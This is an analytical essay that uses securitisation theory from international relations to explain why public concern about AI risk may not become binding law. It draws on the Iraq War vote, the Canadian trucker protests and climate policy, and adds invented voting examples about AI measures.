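# Why public concern about a threat may not become binding policy: securitisation theory and AI risk

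## What is securitisation, and where is the gap?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from international relations and is unrelated to the financial practice of the same name. Scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed the theory around the end of the Cold War, and most later work starts from the version Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). By 2008, researchers had applied it to immigration, HIV/AIDS, transnational crime and minority rights (McDonald, *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, 2008).

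Artificial intelligence is a newer case. Scientists, company heads and politicians have described advanced AI as a danger to humanity, and many people say it worries them, but this concern may not lead to enforceable rules. Securitisation theory helps to locate the gap between worry and law, although its founders were concerned with nearly the opposite problem, that leaders who invoke security can gain too much power too easily.

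### What makes something a security problem?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, security scholars disagreed about how broad their subject should be. Some wanted to limit it to the use of military force, while others wanted to include poverty, migration and the environment. Buzan had given those who wanted a broader subject a scheme of five sectors in which insecurity can arise: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. His Copenhagen colleague Wæver (1995) argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that if security means defending the state and also a growing list of other things, the idea expands to cover all of politics. He therefore asked what turns a problem into a security problem, and answered that elites do so by declaring it one.

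Securitisation theory concerns how a belief in danger takes hold and what that belief then allows people in power to do. It leaves open how large the danger is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares road deaths with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet societies tolerate the accidents, while governments have suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism since September 2001. The number of deaths cannot explain that difference. Likewise, the theory cannot tell us whether advanced AI will prove dangerous.

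### The sequence

The account in the 1998 book follows a fixed order, beginning with a securitising actor, the person or body that presents something as a threat to survival. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, quote the book's list of likely actors: political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups. The actor names a referent object, the thing that is in danger and needs protection. This is usually the state, but it can be a national identity, an industry, an animal species or the planet's climate. In warnings about AI, it is often humanity.

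The actor next claims urgency, arguing that a threat to survival has to come before every other question because those questions won't matter if the referent object perishes. The actor then asks for an exceptional measure, meaning a response that breaks or suspends the ordinary rules of politics, such as emergency powers or a war. Finally, the audience, meaning those whose acceptance the actor needs, accepts or rejects the claim.

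After the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, the French president François Hollande declared in a speech that "France is at war". E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginners' textbook, analyses the speech as an example of securitisation. In its analysis, the referent object was France as a country of liberty, and the threat came from the Islamic State group. Hollande conveyed urgency by saying that the group threatened the whole world and therefore had to be destroyed. The exceptional measures were border controls and a state of emergency.

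Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also distinguished three states an issue can be in. It is non-politicised while governments and the public take no interest in it. It becomes politicised when it enters public policy, where governments spend money on it, legislators debate it and the usual procedures apply. It becomes securitised when an audience accepts it as a threat to survival and so allows those procedures to be set aside. Most regulation of dangerous products is part of ordinary, politicised business, which will matter for AI.

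### Why a warning is only a move

The theory takes its view of language from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that we use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. For example, saying "I bet you ten pounds that it rains tomorrow" is part of making the bet. Philosophers call this kind of utterance a speech act. Since it makes little sense to ask whether a bet is true, the sensible question is whether the speaker succeeded in making one.

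Wæver compared saying "security" to betting, promising and naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. On his account, an official who uses the word describes a danger and also claims a special right to use "whatever means are necessary to block it".

Betting also shows why the words may not be enough. If the other person walks off without accepting, the speaker has only offered a bet. Similarly, an actor who declares a threat to survival has so far made only a securitising move, an attempt to have the issue accepted as such a threat. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the 1998 book's rule that securitisation happens "only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

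Securitising moves sometimes fail. In 2003 the Pentagon wanted a system called Total Information Awareness, which would search personal data for signs of terrorism. The Secretary of Defense, the department's research agency and a review committee all supported it. Officials had made the case for a threat and for a remedy, but they needed the Senate's consent, and the Senate refused. Mark Salter treats the episode as a failed securitisation, in an analysis summarised by Wertman and Kaunert (2022) in INSS's *The Audience in Securitization Theory*.

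Buzan and his colleagues named three "facilitating conditions" that affect a move's chances of success, which Stritzel (2007) sets out in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, with its language of survival and urgency. The speaker also needs enough authority for the audience to take the claim seriously. Finally, features of the alleged threat can help or hinder the move. These conditions affect whether the audience accepts the move, but they do not determine what the audience can do afterwards. Worried citizens can do much less than a senate.

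### An audience without a definition

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde said much more about the speaker than about the audience, which they described as the people the speaker tries to persuade to accept exceptional procedures. This definition depends on the speaker's intentions, and it fits a whole public, a parliament or a room of experts equally well. Stritzel complained that researchers studying real cases often cannot tell which audience matters most, what follows when there are several, or when any of them counts as persuaded. He also asked what acceptance could mean when the speaker is a dictator. McDonald judged the audience so under-theorised that it is effectively outside the framework. Wæver conceded that the term needed a better definition.

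Part of the problem is that the theory changed. In his 1995 chapter, Wæver argued that elites create a security problem by declaring one, whether or not an audience agrees. The 1998 book added the requirement of audience consent without fully giving up the earlier idea, and Stritzel found both on a single page of it. Rita Floyd, another scholar of securitisation, would resolve the tension by dropping the audience from the analysis. She argues that it reflects how Wæver thinks politics should work rather than observation of how it does work. Wertman and Kaunert report her argument and reject it, because they hold that audience approval is essential to any securitisation.

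It is also unclear what counts as acceptance. Baele and Thomson read the 1998 book as requiring the audience to accept both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures. Wertman and Kaunert read it the same way. But Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote a passage that requires only that the argument for a threat gain enough "resonance" to create a platform from which somebody could legitimise emergency measures. If an audience believes in a threat but dislikes the proposed remedy, securitisation has not occurred by the stricter standard, though it may have by the looser one.

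Neither standard comes with a test. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a move, but Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that policies change by degrees. A worse problem for the present question is that this test would miss any audience that accepted a threat but got no new policy. The French case has this weakness. E-IR's chapter counts Hollande's speech as a successful securitisation because air strikes increased and the security forces gained new powers. But Hollande had already ordered the state of emergency when he gave the speech, so his order cannot be evidence that an audience had accepted what he said in it. Evidence of what the French public thought of the measure has to come from elsewhere. Later theorists, including Thierry Balzacq and Paul Roe, tried to repair the concept by separating agreement with a cause from the formal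 power to authorise a measure.

### What counts as binding policy

Binding policy means a rule with legal force and a consequence for breaking it. An example would be a statute that requires AI developers to report serious accidents, with a fine for those that don't.

A declaration meets neither condition, because a government or summit only states an aim, and nothing happens to anyone who ignores it. A voluntary commitment is more definite, because a named party promises to do a particular thing, but that party chose to take on the duty and can generally drop it without breaking any law. One example is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which six technology companies promised audits and board oversight of their most capable models. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his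 ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

Executive orders are hard to classify. They have legal force, but they mainly instruct the president's own officials, and a later president can revoke them. Where Congress has already given the president power over private conduct, as it has with economic sanctions, an order can also bind companies. How an order should be classified therefore depends on whom it obliges to do what, not on its form. An order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It places no duty on developers. An order from June set up government scrutiny of the most advanced models before their release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's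 briefing, describes the scheme as voluntary.

Binding policy also differs from an exceptional measure. If Congress held hearings on AI audits, amended and passed a bill, and left the courts to hear appeals, the law would bind developers without breaking the ordinary rules of politics. In the terms of the 1998 book, AI would then be a politicised issue. Conversely, a government could seize a company's data centres under emergency powers without creating a lasting rule. So the presence or absence of an AI statute does not prove whether a securitising move succeeded.

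### Two breaks

Public concern about a threat can fail to become binding policy at two points. People who believe in the threat may not back a specific response to it, and those with the power to enact a response may not do so even when the public backs it.

Both could be at work in the United States in the autumn of 2026. Polls that year found that large majorities of Americans were worried about AI. The federal response was the voluntary accord. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

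These two facts do not show that the public demanded a law and the government refused one. People who worry about AI do not necessarily believe it threatens survival, since they may be worried about a job, a child's schoolwork or faked videos. Even people who expect a catastrophe may disagree about the remedy. Imagine 100 voters, 80 of whom think AI is a grave danger. Thirty of them want the government to license developers, 25 want a halt to the largest training projects, and 25 want companies to pay for any damage they cause. If each voter backs only their favourite measure, none gets more than 30 votes, even though 80 voters agree about the danger. Real voters can support several measures at once, so the split need not be so bad, but the share of people who are worried is not enough to rule it out. Some worried people may also distrust the government with new powers, or think companies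 should police themselves.

Even if 70 of the 100 agree on licences, they cannot issue one themselves. A federal statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Legislators may have more pressing business or disagree with their voters, and a president may prefer a voluntary arrangement. Any of these can prevent a statute even when the public believes in the danger and knows what it wants done.

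These two problems need different responses. If people believe in a danger but cannot agree on a remedy, someone has to argue for a particular measure and be open about its drawbacks. If people already agree on a measure but it does not pass, further warnings to the public may add very little, because the obstacle is the legislators. Polls that measure only how worried people are cannot distinguish these situations. To do that, researchers need to ask people about a specific measure and then check what legislators did with it.

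## How does accepting a threat differ from backing a response?

In a 2005 article, the political scientist Thierry Balzacq began to distinguish accepting a threat from backing a response to it. Three years later, Paul Roe applied this distinction to the Iraq War, which Britain entered when more of its people opposed it than supported it.

### Moral and formal support

Balzacq argued that the theory in the 1998 book cannot treat securitisation both as a speech act that takes effect when spoken and as something that depends on the audience's consent. A judge who says "I sentence you to five years" does not need the prisoner's agreement, but a prime minister who says that a foreign government threatens the country has to persuade somebody, and may fail.

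He therefore treated securitisation as persuasion, in which a particular speaker works on a particular audience in particular circumstances. In a later definition, quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, he describes the speaker using tools such as metaphors, analogies, stereotypes, emotions and policy instruments to convince the audience that the referent object is critically vulnerable and that somebody must act at once with a policy made for that danger. The same speech may succeed in one year and fail in another, because the audience's response depends on what they already fear and what has just happened.

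If securitisation is persuasion, a speaker may need different kinds of support from different audiences. Balzacq named two kinds. Moral support is an audience's agreement that the threat is real or the cause is right, but it doesn't authorise any measure. Formal support is a decision by a body with the power to authorise a measure. Wertman and Kaunert's INSS article gives the example of a government that wants to go to war. The government would like public support, but it needs a mandate from whichever institution can legally give one. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, which Balzacq co-wrote, uses the term "enabling audience" for the audience that empowers someone to act.

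Balzacq gave no rule for finding that audience, and later conceded that it may be hard to identify because different political regimes value different audiences. Wertman and Kaunert offer a rule. An audience can matter because the law gives it a say (a legal audience) or because the people involved believe its consent is necessary (a political audience). Britain's decision on Iraq does not fit this rule easily.

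### Two stages

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, turned the two kinds of support into two stages. These are identification, in which an audience agrees that something is a security threat, and mobilisation, in which an audience agrees to the extraordinary means of dealing with it. Roe held that the general public can play a valuable part in identification by giving moral support to the claim of a threat, but he thought parliament's formal support was more crucial because it concerns the means.

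An audience can accept that a threat exists without backing the proposed response. Someone who believes that a hostile state has dangerous weapons may still think that an invasion would make matters worse, that inspectors should have more time, or that their own country has no right to attack without wider approval. Many people in Britain held the last of these views in the months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

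### What the British public thought about Iraq

Prime Minister Tony Blair wanted Britain to join the United States in invading Iraq. His main justification was the weapons of mass destruction he believed Saddam Hussein was hiding. He knew early on that he had not persuaded people. LSE's *British political identity and Iraq* quotes a 2002 memo in which he described opinion as "fragile" and proposed changing the government's message to focus on the nature of Saddam's regime.

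By January 2003 the new message had not produced support for a war. *UK, Support for War Falls to New Low* (Travis, 2003) reported an ICM poll for the Guardian in which 47% opposed military action, the highest figure since the previous August, and 81% agreed that a fresh United Nations mandate was essential before any attack.

Another polling firm, MORI, asked people whether they would support Britain joining American-led action against Iraq, with and without UN approval. Ipsos' *Possible War With Iraq* reports that 71% would support it with approval and 22% without. About half the public, then, had no objection in principle to a war with Iraq but objected to starting one without UN approval. Most of them presumably saw some danger in Saddam's government, although a few may have trusted the UN to decide whether there was any.

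MORI's poll of 14–16 March came closer to separating the evidence for the threat from the authority for the war. MORI asked people to suppose that inspectors had found no proof of hidden weapons but that the UN had voted for action anyway. Ipsos' *War With Iraq* (2003) reports that support was then 46% and opposition 41%. When people had to suppose that there was neither proof nor a UN vote, support was 26%, according to The Independent. Proof was missing in both versions, so the UN vote alone raised support by 20 points.

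None of these questions asked people directly whether Iraq was a threat. LSE's article argues that Blair's portrayal of Iraq as a threat succeeded with the public as well as with politicians. The polls about war can't confirm or refute that, because a person could fear Iraq and still oppose the invasion.

The polls are much clearer about the invasion itself. The Irish Times' *British poll tracks advancing support for war* reports that in ICM's last poll before the fighting, 38% approved of a military attack and 44% disapproved. Approval had risen nine points in a month. Ipsos' *Iraq, The Last Pre-War Polls* describes the same movement in every final poll, though opinion was still against both military action and Blair's handling of the crisis. More than a million people had marched against the war in London, according to Strong's (2012) thesis on Blair and public opinion.

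### What the House of Commons decided

Blair put the war to the House of Commons on 18 March 2003. His motion, printed in Hansard (2003), the official record of debates, recognised that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles posed a threat to international peace. It also supported using "all means necessary" to disarm the country. In Roe's terms, Blair was asking MPs to complete both stages in a single vote.

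Rebels in Blair's own Labour Party had tried to separate accepting the threat from backing the war. Their amendment declared that the case for war was not yet established, and an MP could vote for it while believing everything the government had said about Iraq's weapons. It lost by 396 votes to 217 (TheyWorkForYou, *Iraq — Case for war not established*, 2003). The Commons then passed Blair's motion by 412 votes to 149 (TheyWorkForYou, *Iraq — Declaration of War*, 2003), so more than 60 of the MPs who backed the amendment did not vote against the war. Some stayed away; the number of absent MPs rose from 42 in the first vote to 94 in the second. RFE/RL (2003) reported that Britain had already deployed some 45,000 troops, which probably made it harder to vote no. Three ministers had resigned because Blair was going ahead without UN backing.

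*'Securitization' revisited* summarises Roe's finding that the war went ahead with Parliament's formal agreement, although Blair lacked the moral support of public opinion. Roe concluded that formal support was more crucial than moral support. Wertman and Kaunert go further and treat Parliament's decision as both necessary and sufficient in this case. Floyd, who judges success by what is done about a threat and gives no audience a veto, would need neither kind of support to call this a securitisation.

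It is easier to argue that the Commons' consent was sufficient for war than that it was necessary. *Resort To Persuasive Authority* (2006), a conference paper on the legal arguments for the war, points out that British governments had always decided on war and peace by themselves, and it calls the Commons debate a novel precedent. If so, the law did not require Blair to win the vote. By Wertman and Kaunert's rule, the Commons then looks like a political audience, whose consent counted because Blair and the MPs believed it did. Formal power can rest on expectation as well as law, but Roe's distinction still holds because Blair gave MPs a vote on the war and gave the public none.

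Roe also seems to pair the public with the threat and parliament with the means a little too neatly. British voters had views about the war as well as the weapons, and MPs voted on a text that covered both. It is safer to ask whether each audience accepts the threat and whether it backs the measure, and only then whether it has the power to authorise anything.

Public opinion did have some influence on MPs. The Labour MP Lynne Jones wrote in February 2003 that it was affecting votes on Iraq as much as the whips, the party managers who tell MPs how to vote, normally do. A lack of moral support can therefore reduce a government's formal support, though Blair did not lose enough votes to be defeated.

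Approval also grew after the decision. When ICM repeated its question on 22–23 March, with the invasion under way, 54% backed the war and 30% opposed it. It is unclear from the poll why people changed their minds, but they may have wanted to support the troops or accepted Parliament's vote as settling the matter. This majority cannot have caused the decision, because it did not exist when MPs voted.

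Formal support allowed the government to act without the public, but Blair's standing did not survive what followed. Strong (2017) argues in *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair’s war in Iraq* that Blair and his ministers believed what they told the public about Iraq's weapons, but were wrong and failed to make clear how weak their evidence was. Strong's book of the same title cites private polling for the Labour Party after the 2005 election, in which 60% of voters thought the government had lied to the people and Parliament about the reasons for war.

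In the case of Iraq, the state adopted an exceptional measure that more people opposed than supported. The usual complaint about AI is the reverse, that the public wants rules and does not get them. Policy can exceed or fall short of what the public wants because someone other than the public authorises it.

### Audiences that answer back

Many of MORI's respondents said they would support the war if the UN did. They neither accepted nor rejected Blair's case, and the 1998 theory has no category for that response.

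Adam Côté thinks the theory overlooks such answers because it treats audiences as passive. In *Agents without agency*, Côté (2016) reviewed 32 empirical studies of securitisation to find out who the audience was in each and how it took part. The studies described active audiences that helped decide what counted as a threat. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *Social Securitization Theory*, which also reviewed 32 studies, Côté (2015) points out that the usual model lets the audience only refuse or accept, and that accepting both labels the issue a threat and makes the extreme response legitimate.

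If an audience can only say yes or no, it cannot accept a threat while rejecting the proposed remedy. Suppose a government asks parliament for a curfew to stop an epidemic. Parliament agrees that the disease is deadly, but it rejects the curfew and votes money for hospitals instead. Under the two-option model, this would have to count as a yes or a no, whereas Côté would count parliament as a contributor to the policy. An essay in E-International Relations draws a similar point from Mark Salter's work, that an audience can reject the threat or challenge the proposed response.

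Wertman and Kaunert accept much of this but object that Côté still cannot say which audiences a securitising actor has to persuade. His argument also needs qualifying, because an active audience can lack power. The marchers in London actively opposed the war, but MPs still voted for it.

Some audiences go beyond challenging the response and describe it as the real danger. *'Return to sender'* (2025), a British International Studies Association conference paper, calls such a group a "counter-audience". It borrows the philosopher Judith Butler's idea of counter-speech, in which people turn a speaker's words back on the speaker. When a government says that a threat requires emergency measures, the counter-audience replies that the measures threaten freedom. This reply is itself a securitising move, with freedom as the referent object.

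The paper's example is the Canadian protests against pandemic rules. *Canada's Trucker Protests* (Hendrix, 2022) describes how they began in late January 2022 among opponents of a vaccine mandate for cross-border truckers and grew into a campaign against all coronavirus measures, with encampments and blockades in Ottawa and elsewhere. On 14 February the federal government declared a public order emergency. This was the first use of a law Parliament passed in 1988, according to *Canada's Emergencies Act* (2025), a special issue of a law journal. By the time of the declaration, each side was presenting the other's conduct as an emergency.

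A protester of this kind may not doubt the original danger. A trucker could believe that the virus kills people and still think a compulsory vaccine is worse. More evidence about the virus would not resolve that objection, because the objection is to the measure.

*'Return to sender'* also predicts where counter-audiences will appear. People reply in the interval between a warning and its effects, so they have more time to do so when a threat develops slowly or a government adds its measures gradually. The paper mentions climate change and future pandemics as likely cases. This is a conjecture from a single example, but it gives a reason to expect more resistance to measures against distant dangers than to measures against sudden ones.

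### Measuring the two attitudes separately

The British polls gave some incidental evidence of the difference between fearing Iraq and wanting a war. In *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, McGillen (2021) set out to measure such a difference. He uses the term "securitisation attitudes" for both how much of a threat people perceive after a securitising move and how far they support a security response, but he analyses the two as separate outcomes.

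His opening case shows why the distinction matters. In his first televised address from the Oval Office, in 2019, President Trump warned of a crisis at the Mexican border and asked for $5.7 billion to build a barrier. In a Harvard Harris poll, 51% of Americans agreed there was an escalating security crisis, while 49% called it mainly a manufactured political one. The poll also found 49% in favour of the barrier and 51% against.

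These two results probably reflect mostly the same split, but the totals do not prove it. The share who saw a crisis and the share who wanted a barrier add up to exactly 100%, so the two groups could have overlapped almost completely or not at all. To measure the overlap, a researcher needs each person's answers to both questions.

McGillen ran four experiments on whether fear changes these attitudes. Part of the work dealt with threat-based fear, the fear of the danger that a speaker describes. He drew on research into fear appeals, such as health warnings, where "efficacy" refers to whether the recommended response can work and whether people can carry it out. He compared a high-efficacy condition with a low-efficacy one and recorded participants' fear at several points to track its rise and fall. He modelled threat perception and support for the response separately. He also measured defensive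 reactions, including disparaging the message and seeing it as manipulative.

Securitising moves worked best when they aroused fear and then reduced it. When a move frightened people without relieving the fear enough, they reacted more defensively, which contributed to weaker securitisation attitudes. McGillen also tested existential fear, the dread of death itself, and found no effect, though he had expected one.

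McGillen's findings suggest that the way a message handles the remedy can affect whether people believe in the threat. This fits poorly with a strict reading of Roe's two stages, in which people decide whether a threat is real before they consider the means of responding. People who hear of a terrible danger without a convincing answer to it may protect themselves by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating. The participants in these experiments gave opinions but authorised nothing, so the findings concern only moral support.

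### When worried people want different measures

Worried voters who split between remedies may pass none of them, but the result can change if some will accept a second choice. In an invented example, a hundred voters vote yes or no separately on three AI measures: a pause in training the largest models, licences for developers, and a duty to disclose safety test results. A measure needs 51 votes to pass. Seventy voters accept that AI is a serious threat, and the other 30 vote against everything.

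| How the voters behave | Votes for a pause | Votes for licensing | Votes for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 worried voters each back only one measure | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| All 100 voters are worried, and split in the same proportions | about 36 | about 36 | about 29 |
| As in the first row, but 31 of those who want a pause or licensing also accept disclosure | 25 | 25 | 51 |
| The 70 worried voters each accept any of the three | 70 | 70 | 70 |

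In the first row, every measure fails. The second row shows that a campaign of warnings might persuade every remaining voter that AI is a threat and still leave each measure with no more than about 36 votes. In the third row, nobody is more worried than at the start, but 31 voters will accept a second choice, and disclosure becomes law. In the last row, all three measures pass. The outcome depends on how much voters' support overlaps, and the number of worried voters only limits how large that overlap can be.

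Voters may have good reasons to refuse a second choice. Someone who wants a pause might think disclosure would let the government claim to have dealt with the problem, while someone else with the same fears might welcome it as a first step. In real votes, unlike in the example, people who aren't worried about catastrophe may also back a measure. They may want companies to publish their test results to protect consumers, for instance, so a measure could pass with fewer than 51 worried voters.

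A pollster could also get different results from the same voters by changing the question. If the 70 in the last row had to name one favourite, they might well divide 25, 25 and 20 again, and a newspaper could report that only a quarter of the public wants licensing. Each measure would get 70% support if the pollster asked about them one at a time.

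## Is the absence of a binding law a failure?

A securitisation theorist might not call it a failure when a legislature hears years of warnings about AI and passes no binding law, though campaigners probably would. This is because scholars disagree about what a successful securitisation has to produce, and some think the public is often better off when an attempt fails.

### Tests of success

A securitisation is "successful" if it is completed, whether or not it makes anyone safer. The easiest test to meet is audience acceptance, by which a securitisation is complete once the audience accepts the threat, even if the government then does nothing. *‘Securitization’ revisited* presents the theory as a way to explain how "the possibility of a particular policy is created", and a policy can be possible for years before anyone adopts it.

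A more demanding test is whether exceptional measures followed. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, points out that the 1998 book contains support for both tests. She reconciles them by reading the book to mean that a securitisation exists once an audience accepts the threat, but succeeds only once somebody takes extraordinary measures.

Floyd objects that scholars who apply these tests overrule the people they study. If security is whatever people make of it, as the 1998 book holds, a scholar cannot deny that a government's policy is a security policy just because it broke no rules. Her own test has three conditions: an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone under its instructions changes its behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. The change can be extraordinary or routine. She uses the last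 condition to tie the change to the threat, since a government might have launched the same policy anyway, but the tie is loose because she accepts even an insincere justification.

Floyd reserves the term "securitising actor" for those who can act on a threat or order others to act. Anyone else makes a "securitising request". Scientists who sign an open letter about AI would be making a request, and a government that ignored them would not have failed to securitise AI, because it never tried. Under her definition, securitisation can also fail when the outcome is good. If a government warns that it will shut down a company's dangerous project and the company abandons it, the government has nothing left to do, so the securitisation fails even though the warning worked.

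Whether the European Union succeeded in securitising climate change depends on the test. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, notes that many East European governments opposed treating climate change as a security issue because they feared that cutting emissions would damage their economies. The EU still built what she describes as an unprecedentedly rigorous climate regime. If the audience is the member states and all of them must accept that climate change is a security threat, the securitisation failed, though it may have succeeded if a majority is enough. It also failed if success requires exceptional measures, because the EU made its climate rules through its usual procedures.

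Floyd counts the policy as a securitisation. But her test requires officials to have given the threat as their reason, and McDonald (2024) reports in *Emergency measures?* that European governments in the early 2000s rarely if ever justified emissions targets on security grounds. A researcher would have to check what officials said about each measure to decide whether it passes the test, but the rules are equally binding either way.

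Floyd's test also cannot show whether a policy is binding. A government would pass it by calling AI a threat, setting up an office to evaluate new models and naming the threat as its reason, even if no developer had to submit a model.

### When a new law is only politics

By the 1998 book's definitions, an AI law passed through the usual procedures would be a sign of politicisation, not securitisation. People who had warned about AI would still see such a law as a victory, so the theory is an awkward way to explain why AI laws are missing.

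The distinction is harder to apply when the emergency measures are themselves laws. About six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers. That December, the British Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. Neither government bypassed its legislature, yet both measures are standard examples of emergency policy.

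Floyd therefore uses a broader definition of the exception for liberal democracies. It covers new laws and emergency powers that are permissible only because of the threat, as well as the use of existing security agencies or emergency legislation to deal with a new kind of problem. She also reports Roe's 2012 argument that legislators can themselves take part in extraordinary politics, for example by fast-tracking a bill.

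Under this broader definition, an AI statute may or may not be an exceptional measure. A law that let officials seize a data centre without a court order would be one, especially if Congress passed it in three days. A duty to report serious accidents would not be one, since legislators put similar duties on airlines and drug companies without claiming that the nation's survival is at stake.

### Risks instead of threats

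In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) offers a different explanation for security problems that produce no emergency. He argues that securitisation deals with direct causes of harm, while a kind of politics he calls riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible. Riskification presents an issue as a risk to be managed by precaution rather than a threat to be fought by exceptional means.

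If an arsonist is burning down houses in a town, the police can treat him as a threat and hunt for him. The council can also require fire doors and sprinklers, which limit the damage from any fire, whatever its cause. The emergency ends when the police catch the arsonist, but the town will always need fire doors. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's description of such measures as "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability".

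When officials see a danger as a risk, they are more likely to respond with monitoring, standards and plans than with emergency measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) describes this pattern in climate politics, where speakers often use images of apocalypse, but this rarely leads to exceptional measures and more often leads to risk management. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, analysed 388 United Nations and EU documents from 1972 to 2023 and found that treating climate change as a risk and treating it as a threat can mix. The UN treated adaptation to climate change as long-term risk management and influenced the EU to do the same, but the EU at times brought the language of threat back into the UN.

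Floyd rejects riskification because it again lets the analyst decide what officials are doing. If officials regard a routine measure as security policy, she sees no reason to call it something else. The line between riskification and securitisation can also be hard to draw in practice. Morsut and Engen class Covid lockdowns as risk measures because governments explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But stay-at-home orders are also among the most exceptional measures a government can take in peacetime.

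We cannot predict whether a government will pass a law just from knowing that it treats AI as a risk. It could require safety tests by statute, or publish guidance and hope that companies follow it.

### Terrorism and climate change

McDonald compares how the United States, Britain and Australia responded to terrorism and climate change after September 2001. He thinks climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life, yet the three countries treated only terrorism as an emergency.

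| | Terrorism | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| What governments claimed | In 2002 President Bush called for "every tool in our arsenal". In 2003 British and Australian defence papers presented terrorism as a major threat. | The American security strategy of 2002 mentioned it in passing, and the two defence papers of 2003 left it out. By 2022 the American strategy called it potentially existential. |
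| Who accepted the claim | Nearly 90% of Americans supported military action in Afghanistan in October 2001. Congress backed force there in 2001 and in Iraq in 2002. | In 2019 Australians ranked it as the most pressing threat to their country's interests. In 2023 most Americans called it a major threat but gave it low priority. |
| What followed, and how fast | The invasion of Afghanistan began within four weeks of the attacks. The Patriot Act followed within seven, and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. | The Bush and Howard governments rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. By 2024 states had still not agreed on penalties for missing emissions targets. |

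In the early 2000s the three governments did not present climate change as an urgent threat, so there was no securitising move for the public to accept or reject. In later years governments called it a threat and much of the public agreed, but no emergency measures followed, which is closer to the situation people complain about with AI. Wæver noted in 2007 that climate change posed this problem for his theory. McDonald adds that Australians' concern about climate change tends to fall when a government commits to act on it, which suggests that many of them accept the threat more readily than the cost of a response.

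The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that Americans expected large benefits soon, at an acceptable cost, from strong action against terrorism but not from action on climate change. McDonald finds this plausible but thinks it gives too little weight to the choices of political leaders. The Bush administration accepted the enormous cost of two wars while describing action on climate change as too expensive. McDonald concludes that the leaders' ideology was the main reason for the difference.

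His comparison cannot really establish that. As he acknowledges, terrorist attacks are sudden and have identifiable perpetrators, whereas nobody can attribute a single flood to climate change with certainty. The United States could also invade Afghanistan on its own, but no country can stop climate change alone. These differences would favour action on terrorism under almost any leader. The Biden administration had very different beliefs about the climate from the Bush administration, and it still took no exceptional measures.

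McDonald also sets a high bar for what counts as an emergency measure. His examples include an international ban on fossil fuels and military intervention in countries that burn a lot of them. A researcher who looked only for measures like these would miss Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an ordinary statute that legally requires the government to cut emissions.

### Is it bad when no emergency follows?

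Wæver usually prefers to keep issues off the security agenda. He favours desecuritisation, which means moving an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics, where people can object to a proposal and compare it with others. Emergency treatment tends to bring secrecy and cut debate short.

Much of the evidence for Wæver's side comes from the war on terror. McDonald lists secret CIA prisons and restrictions on civil liberties that fell disproportionately on Muslim minorities, and he notes that the main policies are still largely in place. The British government detained 16 men under a power to hold foreign suspects without charge. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in December 2004 that the power was disproportionate and discriminatory, and it ended in 2005.

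Treating a slow danger as a security issue can also lead governments to choose the wrong measures. *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, which draws on policy documents and focus groups in Britain, describes a policy skewed towards short-term decisions that do little about longer-term threats. McLaren and Corry (2023) argue that when people treat their way of life as the thing under threat, policy shifts from rapid emissions cuts to promised technologies that seem to disturb that way of life less, such as geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate system).

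On this view, legislators may be doing their job when they respond to a frightening claim about AI by demanding evidence, narrowing the bill or voting it down.

Legislators who decline to act on false alarms may also fail to act on true ones. Suppose they hear ten alarms, only one of them true, and each calls for a law that costs one unit. Passing all ten laws is better than passing none if the real danger would do 50 units of harm and its law would prevent that harm, but not if the danger would do only five. Passing only the law that addresses the real danger would be better still, but identifying it takes time, and some harms are irreversible.

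A missing law is a failure in the sense that matters to the public if the danger is real, the law would have reduced it, and the law's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. A researcher could apply all the tests of success without finding out whether any of these conditions holds.

Floyd argues that some threats do warrant emergency treatment. Her 2018 article sets out conditions adapted from the just war tradition. There must be a real threat to something that deserves protection, those who order the response must be sincere, and the response must be proportionate and have a reasonable chance of success. She applies separate standards to starting, continuing and ending a securitisation, so a justified emergency would not permit permanent emergency powers.

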